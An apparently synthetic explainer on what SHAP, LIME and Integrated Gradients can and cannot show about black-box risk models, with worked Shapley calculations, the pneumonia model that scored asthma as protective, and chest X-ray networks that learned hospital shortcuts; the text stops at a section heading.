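# What SHAP and other local explanations can and cannot show about black-box models in medicine, credit and justice

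## How a local explanation of a risk score is computed

A local explanation accounts for one prediction from a statistical model, such as one patient's risk of dying in hospital. Hospitals, lenders and courts use such models to estimate how likely a person is to fall ill, miss a repayment or reoffend. Many of the models are too complicated for anyone to read, so a separate explanation is added to the score. It is usually a short list of the person's characteristics, each with a signed number for how far it pushed the score up or down. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best-known method for computing these numbers, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which is based on a rule from game theory for sharing a payment among players. LIME, a slightly older method, produces a similar list in a different way.

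### The model and its score

A hospital risk model is fitted to the records of past patients, called the training data. Each record holds a set of features (age, blood pressure, laboratory results) and a label, such as whether the patient died. A fitting procedure adjusts the model until its scores follow the labels. A flexible model can also learn chance patterns in the training data that do not recur in new patients, which is called overfitting. To detect it, developers test the model on held-out data, which are records not used in training. External validation is a harder test that uses patients from another hospital or period.

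The usual measure of success is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review in which models of infection after surgery had a median AUC of about 0.79 in external validation. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so a model can have a high AUC and still estimate everyone's risk at twice its true value.

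An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches every score. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a primer for clinical researchers, gives examples including logistic regression, which adds up one weighted term per feature, and the decision tree. A black-box model is one in which a person cannot follow the path from inputs to score. Some black boxes are secret because a company sells the score and keeps the formula to itself. Others are open to inspection but too complex to follow. A random forest or a gradient-boosted model combines the outputs of many decision trees, often hundreds, and a deep neural network passes its inputs through a very large number of small operations.

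A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all cases, whereas a local explanation describes one case. In a linear model the two are closely related. If predicted risk rises by 0.4 percentage points for each year of age, that coefficient is a global explanation of the effect of age. It also gives a local explanation once a patient is compared with someone else. For a patient of 75, age adds 6 points compared with an average patient of 60. Multiplying 75 by 0.4 gives 30 points, which is the difference between this patient and a newborn. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that multiplying a coefficient by a value hides a comparison with zero. A feature attribution, which is a number for how much an input contributed to a prediction, always requires a comparison. The cases used for that comparison are called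 the reference data, baseline or background.

### LIME: a simple model near one case

A black box has no coefficient to read off. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed obtaining one by experiment. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), requires only sending inputs to the model and observing its outputs.

The program first makes many variants of the case, each with some randomly chosen parts switched off. In a text these are words, and in an image they are patches of similar pixels, which the program greys out. It then sends every variant through the black box and records the score. Next it weights each variant by its closeness to the original case, so that a variant with two words missing counts for more than one with twenty missing. Finally it fits a simple model, normally a linear one with a handful of features, to the weighted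 scores. The coefficients of that simple model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g),$$

where $f$ is the black box, $g$ the simple model, $\pi_x$ the weighting by closeness to the case $x$, $L$ the weighted squared gap between the outputs of $f$ and $g$, and $\Omega$ a penalty on complicated choices of $g$. In the paper's medical illustration a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache in favour of that diagnosis and the absence of fatigue against it.

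Lists like this can expose a bad model that has passed its tests. Ribeiro and his co-authors trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from those about atheism, and it got 94% of the held-out messages right. LIME explanations of a few predictions showed that some of the influential words were "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

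The method has weaknesses, some of which its inventors acknowledge. If the black box is strongly nonlinear even near the case, there may be no straight line that describes it well there, so they suggest reporting how well the line fits. Someone also has to choose how fast the weights fall with distance, and no choice is obviously right. Lundberg and Lee add that LIME's weights are chosen by rule of thumb, and that with these weights the coefficients can fail to add up to the prediction, or a feature's coefficient can fall when the model is changed to rely on that feature more.

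### The Shapley formula

SHAP divides credit using a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. *Practical guide to SHAP analysis* (Ponce‐Bobadilla, Schmitt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the method with a hypothetical three-drug treatment that produces a response in 90% of patients. Drug A alone produces a response in 40%. It adds 20 percentage points when given with drug B, 5 when given with drug C, and 10 when given with both. Shapley's method considers every order in which the drugs could be added one at a time and averages A's contribution across those orders. The average is 20.83 points for A, and the same procedure gives 33.33 for B and 35.83 for C, which add up to 90 apart from rounding.

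For a model with $d$ features, the SHAP value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

$D$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $S$ runs over every subset of them that leaves out $i$. The value function $v(S)$ stands for the model's score when only the features in $S$ are known. The square bracket is the change in the score when feature $i$ also becomes known. The fraction in front is the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The features in $S$ can be ordered in $|S|!$ ways and those after $i$ in $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways, out of $d!$ possible orders of all the features.

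Most of the difficulty sits in $v$. A doctor can leave a drug out of a treatment, but a fitted model normally needs a value in every field. The program therefore gives the features in $S$ the patient's own values and fills the remaining fields from the reference data, then averages the resulting scores. (Marginal SHAP fills them in regardless of the known features, conditional SHAP so as to agree with them.)

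Lundberg and Lee list three requirements for any method that explains a score as a sum of one number per feature. The numbers must add up to the score, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The Shapley formula is appealing because, once $v$ is fixed, it is the only one that meets all three.

### One patient, worked by hand

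Suppose a hospital model predicts death from three yes-or-no features: high blood lactate (a sign that tissues may be short of oxygen), low blood pressure, and age over 75. A patient with none of these has a predicted risk of 5%. High lactate and low blood pressure each add 10 percentage points, and age over 75 adds 5. If a patient has both high lactate and low blood pressure, the model adds a further 25 points. These 25 points are an interaction, an effect that two or more features have only in combination. A patient with all three features scores 5 + 10 + 10 + 5 + 25 = 55%.

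The reference patient has none of the three features. The value function has eight entries, one for each set of features that the program copies from the patient whose score is being explained while leaving the others at their reference values.

| Features copied from the patient | Model's score |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Lactate | 15% |
| Blood pressure | 15% |
| Age | 10% |
| Lactate and blood pressure | 50% |
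| Lactate and age | 20% |
| Blood pressure and age | 20% |
| All three | 55% |

For lactate there are four differences to average. Added to nothing, it raises the score from 5 to 15, a gain of 10, and this difference has weight 1/3. Added to age alone it again gains 10, with weight 1/6. Added to blood pressure alone it raises the score from 15 to 50, a gain of 35 with weight 1/6, and added to blood pressure and age it takes 20 to 55, again 35, with weight 1/3. So

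$$\phi_{\text{lactate}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(10) + \tfrac{1}{6}(10) + \tfrac{1}{6}(35) + \tfrac{1}{3}(35) = 22.5.$$

Adding lactate raises the score by 10 in the half of all orders where it comes before blood pressure, and by 35 in the half where it comes after. Its value is the average, 22.5. Blood pressure has the same role in the model, so its value is also 22.5. Adding age always raises the score by 5, so its value is 5.

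The three values sum to 50 percentage points, which is the patient's 55% minus the reference patient's 5%. In general, the attributions add up exactly to the prediction minus the average prediction on the reference data, a property called completeness. This makes the chart easy to read, since every point of the difference appears in some bar. But completeness constrains only the total, and many different models can produce the same total and even the same bars.

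Consider a second model with no interaction at all. It too starts at 5%, and it adds 22.5 points for high lactate, 22.5 for low blood pressure and 5 for age. The same patient scores 55%, and the SHAP values against the same reference are again 22.5, 22.5 and 5. Nothing on the chart tells the two models apart. Now change the lactate field to normal and leave the rest alone. The first model's score drops from 55% to 20%, because the 10 points for lactate and the 25 for the combination go together. The second model's score drops only to 32.5%. A clinician who took the bar of 22.5 for the difference that a normal lactate would make to the score would be right about one model and 12.5 points short on the other. (In both cases the drop is a fact about the model's output, not a forecast of what treatment would achieve.)

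SHAP gives each feature a single number, so it splits the 25 shared points equally between the two features. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, defend that division with a small user study. They showed 34 people a decision tree for disease risk in which fever and cough together raised the risk from an average of 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. An equal split was the most common answer. This is fair evidence that people find the rule natural, but it does not show whether someone who sees only two equal bars could tell that an interaction produced them.

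The same paper offers a better solution, which is to report the interactions separately, though most users still see the bar chart. SHAP interaction values form a table with a row and a column for every feature. For the first model above, the table would hold 10 for lactate alone, 10 for blood pressure alone, 5 for age, and 12.5 in each of the two cells where lactate and blood pressure meet. These values recover the model in full, and the second model would have zeros in those two cells. The table can be large, since a model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs, and an effect that needs three features at once is still spread over pairs and single features.

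### The choice of reference patient

The bars also depend on who the patient is compared with. Suppose the model and patient are the same as in the first example, but the reference patient already has low blood pressure, with normal lactate and age under 75, and scores 15%. Copying blood pressure from the patient now changes nothing, so its SHAP value is 0. Because blood pressure is already low, copying lactate always adds 35 percentage points. The SHAP values are now 35 for lactate, 0 for blood pressure and 5 for age, which sum to 40, the difference between 15% and 55%.

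Low blood pressure has gone from the joint largest contribution to none, although neither the patient nor the model has changed. Both sets of numbers are correct. The first breaks down the patient's extra risk compared with someone who has none of the three features, and the second compared with someone whose blood pressure is also low. The second comparison may well be more useful on a ward where every patient has low blood pressure.

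Programs usually use many reference patients rather than one. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) explains that the values against a set of reference cases are the plain average of the values against each one. If half of the reference patients resembled the first of the two above and half the second, the bars would show 28.75 for lactate, 11.25 for blood pressure and 5 for age. Averaging avoids the arbitrary choice of one person, but the values still depend on the group, because a set of reference patients from intensive care will include more people with low blood pressure than one from a general clinic.

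Even the way a field is coded can change its attribution. Chen and colleagues compare two forms of a linear model that give identical predictions, one coding men as 0 and the other as 1. With a reference of all zeros, being male has an attribution of 0 in the first form and −10 in the second. With the average of the data as the reference, the two attributions are equal.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the uniqueness result loses its meaning because the theorem singles out one answer only for a given value function, and different ways of defining that function can lead to very different attributions. Chen and colleagues accept that the versions differ, but reply that each satisfies the requirements for its own value function and that any measure of importance runs into similar trouble when features are correlated. They also treat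 the choice of reference as a way to ask different questions, such as why an older man has a high risk relative to other older men. This seems a sound defence of the method, provided that the chart is labelled with the question it answers. Sarpong and Commey (2026) reach much the same view in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* after surveying the whole family of methods, and propose a ten-item checklist so that researchers state the assumptions behind their attributions.

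### Two to the power of d

The formula needs $v(S)$ for every subset of features. Each feature is either in a subset or out of it, so $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets. Three features gave eight rows in the table above. The public heart-disease data that Padmanabhan and colleagues use as their example have 11 features and therefore 2,048 subsets. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, and 100 have about $10^{30}$. For each subset, the model has to be run once for every reference patient. No known shortcut works for all models, because the general problem is NP-hard.

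KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP itself, gets round this by sampling. It relies on the fact that Shapley values are also the solution of a regression. Each subset becomes one row of data, with a 1 for every feature in the subset, a 0 for every other feature, and $v(S)$ as the outcome. A linear fit to all the rows returns the exact SHAP values as its coefficients, on condition that a subset of size $|S|$ has the weight

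$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

The weight is greatest for very small and very large subsets. With ten features, a subset of one or nine counts 70 times as much as a subset of five. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, so the fit must pass through both points exactly, which guarantees completeness. The procedure is a form of LIME that uses these weights instead of closeness and drops the penalty on complexity. KernelSHAP draws a manageable number of subsets, runs the model on them, and fits the regression to the results.

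KernelSHAP works for any model, but it relies on sampling, so two runs on the same patient can give somewhat different values for each feature. The values add up to the right total in every run, so a correct total doesn't show that the individual values have converged. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a variant of KernelSHAP that pairs each subset with its complement came closest to the true values for a given amount of computation on data with 10 and 79 features. On data with 280 features, methods that spent more samples on the features that were harder to estimate did better.

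TreeSHAP avoids sampling but applies only to models made of decision trees. A tree takes each patient through a series of yes-or-no questions to an end point, or leaf, that holds a score. Only the features on the path to a leaf can affect whether a patient gets there, so TreeSHAP doesn't need to list subsets of all the features. It goes through the tree once and tracks, at each branch, the proportion of subsets of each size that would go each way. Lundberg and colleagues show that the amount of computation then grows with the number of leaves and the square of the depth, instead of doubling with every added feature. Their program took 0.08 seconds to explain one prediction from a model with 100 features and 1,000 trees, ten levels deep.

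TreeSHAP has two variants. Interventional TreeSHAP computes exact marginal SHAP values against a set of reference patients. Path-dependent TreeSHAP uses no separate reference set. When a tree splits on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training patients who went that way. Chen and colleagues class this as a biased estimate of conditional SHAP values. If a paper's stated method is only "TreeSHAP", readers therefore cannot tell which of the two quantities its charts show.

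### Heatmaps

For an image the features are pixels, and an attribution becomes a heatmap laid over the picture. Shapley values are awkward here, because a picture of 100 by 100 pixels already has 10,000 features. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients, which fades the picture in from a reference image, usually a black one, and at each step measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel. The attribution of a pixel is its total change in brightness multiplied by its average sensitivity along the way:

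$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

with $F$ the network, $x$ the picture and $x'$ the reference. Between 20 and 300 sensitivity calculations suffice, and completeness holds again, up to small numerical error: the pixels sum to the score of the picture minus the score of the reference. The two methods can still disagree. If the score is the smaller of two inputs, which rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first and the Shapley value gives half to each. The 2017 paper also presented the method as the only one of its kind with certain properties, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples, and they supply new conditions under which it is unique.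 The dependence on a reference takes a very concrete form in pictures. With a black reference, a black pixel has no distance to travel and gets an attribution of zero, whatever its importance to the network. On a chest X-ray air shows up dark, so a finding that consists of air where there should be none could hardly appear on such a map. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) raises the possibility that no reference suits every image.

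### How common SHAP is in clinical papers

Padmanabhan and colleagues write that many regard SHAP as the "gold standard" for explaining single predictions, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) calls Shapley values the de facto standard for feature attribution. These are impressions, but Sun and colleagues counted the methods used for one complication, infection after surgery. They searched the literature up to July 2026 for explainable models and found 77 studies with 98 models. Forty of the models were black boxes with an explanation added afterwards, and the largest group of these, with 18 models, combined SHAP with an ensemble such as a random forest. Most of the other 58 were interpretable models, about half of them regressions that the researchers explained by their coefficients. SHAP thus leads among explanations of black boxes in this field,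 but more than half of the models did not need it. The review included only models that came with some explanation of their overall behaviour, so it cannot show how many clinical models have none, and the proportions may differ in other branches of medicine. Sun and colleagues also found that many studies did not fully justify their choice of explanation or fully define their features, which makes the labels on an explanation's bar chart hard for a clinician to interpret.

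## The pneumonia model that scored asthma as protective

A chart of SHAP values can describe a model correctly and still mislead a doctor who uses it to decide on treatment. A well-known example comes from the 1990s, when researchers at the University of Pittsburgh, Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere tried to predict which patients would survive pneumonia. They hoped to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, where care is cheaper and usually more comfortable.

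### The data and the models

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues fitted eight types of model to the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Each record had 46 features, including age, asthma, blood tests and X-ray findings. The models predicted whether a patient would die in hospital, as about 11% did. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

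To suit the project's purpose, the researchers judged each model by the death rate among the patients it ranked as safest, for example the 30% with the lowest predicted risk. At 30%, the death rate was below 1.5% for every model. At all the levels they examined, from 10% to 60%, the eight models were within one percentage point of each other. The eight included logistic regression, a set of learned rules, and a neural network with eight hidden units and about 600 weights, which is tiny by current standards.

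AUCs for these patients appeared much later, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), which used the same records and the same split into training and test patients. Rich Caruana had worked on the original project. The table lists these results alongside those from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). The 2005 study had 2,287 patients, some of them treated at home, and predicted death, severe complications or an emergency admission to intensive care.

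| Model | Death, 14,199 inpatients | Dire outcome, 2,287 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.774 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | – |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | – |
| Additive model, single features | 0.854 | – |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | – |
| Learned rules | – | 0.851 |
| Simple Bayes | – | 0.854 |
| Best neural network | about 0.86 | 0.863 |

The neural network's figure for the inpatients is approximate, because Caruana and colleagues state only that it beat logistic regression by about 0.02. They also mention a much wider gap on another dataset, 0.86 against 0.77, and these numbers match the 2005 study. Much of that gap comes from a weak logistic regression, whose AUC fell from 0.829 with 800 training patients to 0.774 with 1,601. The study's researchers suggest that the drop may be due to how they selected its variables. The rules and the simple Bayes model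 were not significantly worse than the network. Although dated, these figures indicate that the project could give up its neural network with little loss of accuracy.

### How asthma came to lower the score

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule learner, which produced rules such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk". Another program then chose the set of rules with the least costly errors. According to Caruana and colleagues, one rule learned from the pneumonia data was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

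This contradicts medical knowledge, but the pattern in the records was real. Doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be at very high risk and usually sent them straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds in his slides *Transparent ML* that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. Early and intensive treatment brought their death rate below average.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that under ordinary care pneumonia kills 10% of patients without asthma and 20% of those with it, and that intensive care lowers the asthmatics' risk to 5%. If 90% of asthmatics go to intensive care, 6.5% of all asthmatics die. A model fitted to these records will correctly predict a risk of 6.5% for an asthmatic and 10% for anyone else. But if a hospital acts on the prediction and sends asthmatics home, their risk will be 20% or more. This is confounding by treatment,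 in which the records mix the effect of the illness with the effect of the care doctors gave because of it. None of the 46 features described a patient's treatment, so a model could not separate the two effects.

The account of the rule relies on the memories of people who took part. The 1995 and 1997 papers don't mention the rule, and Caruana and colleagues don't report how many asthmatics went to intensive care. The pattern has better support, because they found it again when they fitted a new model to the 14,199 patients.

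### Why the project dropped the neural network

If the rule learner had learned the asthma pattern, the neural network almost certainly had too. The team could have removed the asthma feature, trained the network without asthmatics, or relabeled them as having died, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else was wrong with it. For instance, if pregnant women also received unusually intensive care, the network might rate pregnancy as protective without anyone noticing. Logistic regression had the same fault with asthma, but a person could see the negative weight and change it.

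Later findings support their caution. The 2015 model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care is again the reason. The original project had missed both patterns. According to the conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease. The old neural network probably had learned such patterns, the abstract says, but no one reports having tested this.

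A careful reader could also have expected trouble from the study's design, before seeing any explanation of any model. Cooper and colleagues wrote in 1997 that their approach assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They had data only on inpatients, and they considered it unethical to assign patients to home or hospital at random. The assumption fails for patients such as asthmatics, but the reader would not have known which patients to worry about.

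### An additive model and its curves

The model that Caruana and colleagues fitted in 2015 is a generalized additive model with pairwise terms, or GA2M. It has the form

$$g(\mathrm{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $\mathrm{E}[y]$ is the predicted probability of death, and $g$ converts it to log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving. The constant $\beta_0$ sets the baseline. Each $f_j$ is a curve for one feature, and each $f_{ij}$ is a surface for two features together, which the researchers draw as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every $f_j$ is a straight line and there are no $f_{ij}$ terms.

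The fitting program builds the curves from many small decision trees, then searches for pairs of features that account for what the curves leave unexplained. The 46 features form 1,035 possible pairs, and the final model kept 10 of them, giving it 56 terms. The program repeats the fit on 100 resamples of the data and uses the spread of the results to draw each curve's error bars.

The height of a curve at the patient's value on the horizontal axis is the number of log-odds points that the feature adds to the score or subtracts from it. Each added point multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7. The age curve is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. If the baseline risk is 10% and all other terms are zero, the predicted risk is about 8% at age 40 and about 14% at age 86.

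The curves also reveal oddities in the data. The age curve drops after 100, which Caruana and colleagues attribute to mild overfitting, since very few patients were that old. The heart-rate curve hardly changes between 40 and 120 beats per minute because no patient has a recorded value in that range. The database stored both normal and missing heart rates as zero, and 91% of patients had a zero.

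A doctor who finds a faulty curve can change it. Asthma is a yes-or-no feature, so its curve has only two points, and the doctor can set the term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The other terms don't change, and because each term averages zero over the training patients, removing one doesn't shift the predictions up or down overall. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) shows how to repair the drop after age 100 differently, by requiring that the curve never fall as age increases.

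Caruana and colleagues note that deleting the asthma column and refitting the model would change the remaining curves, because features are correlated. The model might then attribute part of the apparent protection to wheezing or chronic lung disease. Editing the asthma term avoids this, but it doesn't supply the right value. Setting the term to zero treats asthma as irrelevant, although the researchers believe that asthmatics are at much higher risk without hospital care. The records can't be used to estimate a better value because they contain no asthmatics treated at home.

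The same paper applied the method to a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The training data had 195,901 patients and 3,956 features. The additive model had an AUC of 0.783, the same as boosted trees and higher than logistic regression at 0.752. But it had 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to read in full, so the researchers explained three patients by listing the six terms that raised each one's risk most. One patient with a predicted risk of 93% had been an inpatient 40 times, 19 of them in the past year. The six listed contributions are exact, but they add up to only about 1.5 points of log-odds, less than a third of the roughly 5-point gap between this patient's risk and the average of 9%. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, argue for similar reasons that the line between interpretable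 and black-box models is subjective, and that even logistic regression can become too complicated to understand.

### What SHAP would have shown

SHAP did not exist when the project dropped its neural network, but it would probably have shown the asthma effect mainly on asthmatics' charts. Suppose the network lowered the predicted risk by 5 percentage points for asthma, whatever the patient's other features, and one in ten of the reference patients had asthma. The SHAP value of asthma would then be −4.5 points for every asthmatic and +0.5 for everyone else. An asthmatic's chart would have a visible bar on the protective side, while on other patients' charts the bar would probably be too short for asthma to make a list of the top features.

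The bar of −4.5 would correctly describe the network, and a doctor could have used it to find the fault. Most doctors know that asthma does not protect against pneumonia, and the bar would have appeared while an asthmatic patient was waiting for a decision. SHAP would also have had an advantage over the method the project used. The team used a different model to infer what was in the network, and that model happened to miss chest pain and heart disease. SHAP values are computed from the network itself, so a patient with a history of chest pain would also have had a bar for chest pain if the network used that feature.

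To find the fault this way, someone who knows the medicine has to look at the chart for an asthmatic patient, or at a plot of many patients' values, and be willing to doubt a model that has tested well. A doctor who trusts the model may take the asthma bar as reassurance that the patient can go home. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, an article from a British research group on causality in healthcare, describes how easily this happens. If a chart gives low blood pressure as the main reason for a high sepsis score, a clinician will naturally assume that sepsis made the pressure fall. That may be true, but the chart is evidence only about which inputs the model used. CHAI is fairly optimistic that clinicians who know of this danger can distinguish what the model used from what happened in the patient.

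On balance, SHAP would have been useful to the people who checked this model before anyone used it. An auditor can pick out asthmatics, pregnant women and other groups who receive special care, and can ask specialists about every SHAP value with a surprising sign. Giving a busy doctor a SHAP chart to justify discharging a patient is much less safe. The additive model has the advantage that its asthma term is visible without anyone having to choose an asthmatic patient first, though somebody still has to recognise that the term is wrong.

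### Describing, predicting and explaining

Carriero and colleagues classify the information in such a chart using the statistician Galit Shmueli's distinction between description, prediction and explanation. Description summarises patterns in the data, such as which characteristics are more common among women with breast cancer. Prediction aims to estimate future patients' risks accurately, using whatever patterns work. Explanation establishes causes, so that one can say what would happen if a patient stopped smoking. Carriero and colleagues argue that SHAP and similar methods are descriptive. A prediction model learns associations from its training data, so an account of how the model works describes those associations, even though people call it an explanation.

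They illustrate this with data on kidney disease from a simulation they wrote, so they know the true causes. In the simulation, smoking raises blood pressure, and high blood pressure, age and diabetes cause kidney disease. Diabetes also leads doctors to prescribe insulin, which has no effect on the kidneys. The data include only patients in hospital, and both age and kidney disease make a hospital stay more likely. The researchers trained a gradient-boosted model on 20,000 simulated patients with four features: smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin. It had an AUC of 0.80 on 100,000 new patients, and its predicted risks matched the observed rates. They then computed SHAP values with TreeSHAP.

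Insulin was the most important feature, although it does nothing to the kidneys. The model had no information on diabetes, so insulin served as a proxy for it. A patient who stopped taking insulin because of the chart would gain nothing and could be seriously harmed. Smoking ranked last, although it is a cause, because it added little to the prediction once the model had the patient's blood pressure.

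Age had the wrong sign, with older patients getting lower predicted risks. This happened because the data included only hospital patients, an effect known as collider bias. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 younger people and 50 of 1,000 older people have kidney disease, and that all of them are in hospital. Of the people without it, 1% of the younger and 20% of the older are in hospital for some other reason. Then about 20 of the 30 younger patients in hospital have kidney disease, but only 50 of the 240 older ones do, even though the disease is more common among older people in the whole population.

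The result for age complicates the case for using SHAP to flag faulty models. Carriero and colleagues point out that it may be better to keep age in a model meant for similar hospitals, because the association is real there. An effect in a surprising direction therefore doesn't prove that a model is faulty, and deleting every counterintuitive feature would make some good models worse. Whether the direction matters depends on what the model is for. Caruana likewise says in his 2022 slides that the unedited pneumonia model is right for an insurer, who wants to know how patients fare under existing care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The asthma term was dangerous because it reflected the care that asthma patients were getting, and using the model to decide on treatment would have taken that care away.

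### What a causal reading requires

Reading a SHAP value as an estimate of what would happen if somebody changed the feature requires assumptions that neither SHAP nor a high AUC can check. The feature must be something people can change in a well-defined way. The model's inputs must include all the important common causes of the feature and the outcome, which in the simulation would have meant recording diabetes. The inputs must not include steps through which the feature acts, or the SHAP value will miss part of the effect, as it did for smoking. The way patients entered the data must not have created the association, as it did for age in the hospital sample. The data must include comparable patients with and without the feature, and the model must fit both groups well. Even then, an interaction can make the SHAP value differ from the effect of the change for a particular patient, as it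 did for lactate in the worked example.

Carriero and colleagues say that such assumptions typically hold for at most one variable in a model, usually a treatment the researchers set out to study. Researchers can design a model to predict a patient's risk with and without that treatment, but this doesn't make the bars for the other variables causal. Epidemiologists call the mistake of reading every coefficient in an ordinary regression as causal the Table 2 fallacy, after the table in which many papers list all their coefficients. Some newer versions of the Shapley value take causes into account, but they require a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, and this is rarely available for a clinical model with many features.

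Even a causally correct bar for asthma would not have shown where to treat the patient. A doctor cannot remove a patient's asthma but can choose between hospital and home, so the doctor needs to compare that patient's risk in each place. That requires data on patients treated in each place and a model that includes the place of treatment as an input. Cooper and colleagues announced in 1997 that they would build such models from a new set of patients, some of whom had stayed at home. The 2005 study used those patients, but its models' inputs included only what a doctor could know before deciding on admission, so their predictions still reflected both how ill people were and the care they later received.

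## Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital instead of the disease

The asthma pattern in the pneumonia records came from how doctors treated patients with asthma. An X-ray model can also learn from things with no medical meaning, such as the letter that marks the left or right side of a film. Such a signal, called a shortcut, predicts the label in the collected data but has nothing to do with the condition the model is meant to detect. Two studies of chest X-rays, one on pneumonia and one on COVID-19, used heatmaps alongside other methods to trace shortcuts that neural networks had learned or could learn.

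### A pneumonia detector in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays, of which 112,120 came from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from the Indiana University network. They trained one type of neural network, with about seven million parameters, on X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai, or both. The table gives its AUC for pneumonia on X-rays left out of training.

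| Training films | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

The networks trained on films from only one of the two large sources did significantly worse on films from the other. Their results at Indiana did not differ significantly from their results at the source where they were trained, but Indiana had only 39 films with pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise.

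The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on the mixed films, far better than on either hospital's films separately. This is possible because the hospitals had very different rates of pneumonia: 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films had the label, against 1.2% at the NIH. Most of the Mount Sinai films came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai films from radiologists' reports also counted pneumonia as present when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

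Because pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai films than in the NIH films, a rule that ignores the picture and ranks every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film has an AUC of 0.861. In the full collection, about 91% of the pneumonia films came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the films without pneumonia came from the NIH. When one film of each kind is picked at random, about 73% of pairs have the pneumonia film from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, and the rule ranks all of these correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both films come from the same hospital and the rule is right half the time, which brings the total to about 86%.

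To test whether the network exploited this difference, Zech and his co-authors built five artificial collections of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on mixed films from the two hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the mixed films and fell to 0.641 at Indiana. The researchers changed only the rates, so this is the study's best evidence that the network used the hospital as a clue. Unlike the noise in overfitting, the hospital signal recurs in every new film from the same two hospitals, so testing on ordinary held-out data cannot reveal that the network relies on it.

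### How a network can tell hospitals apart

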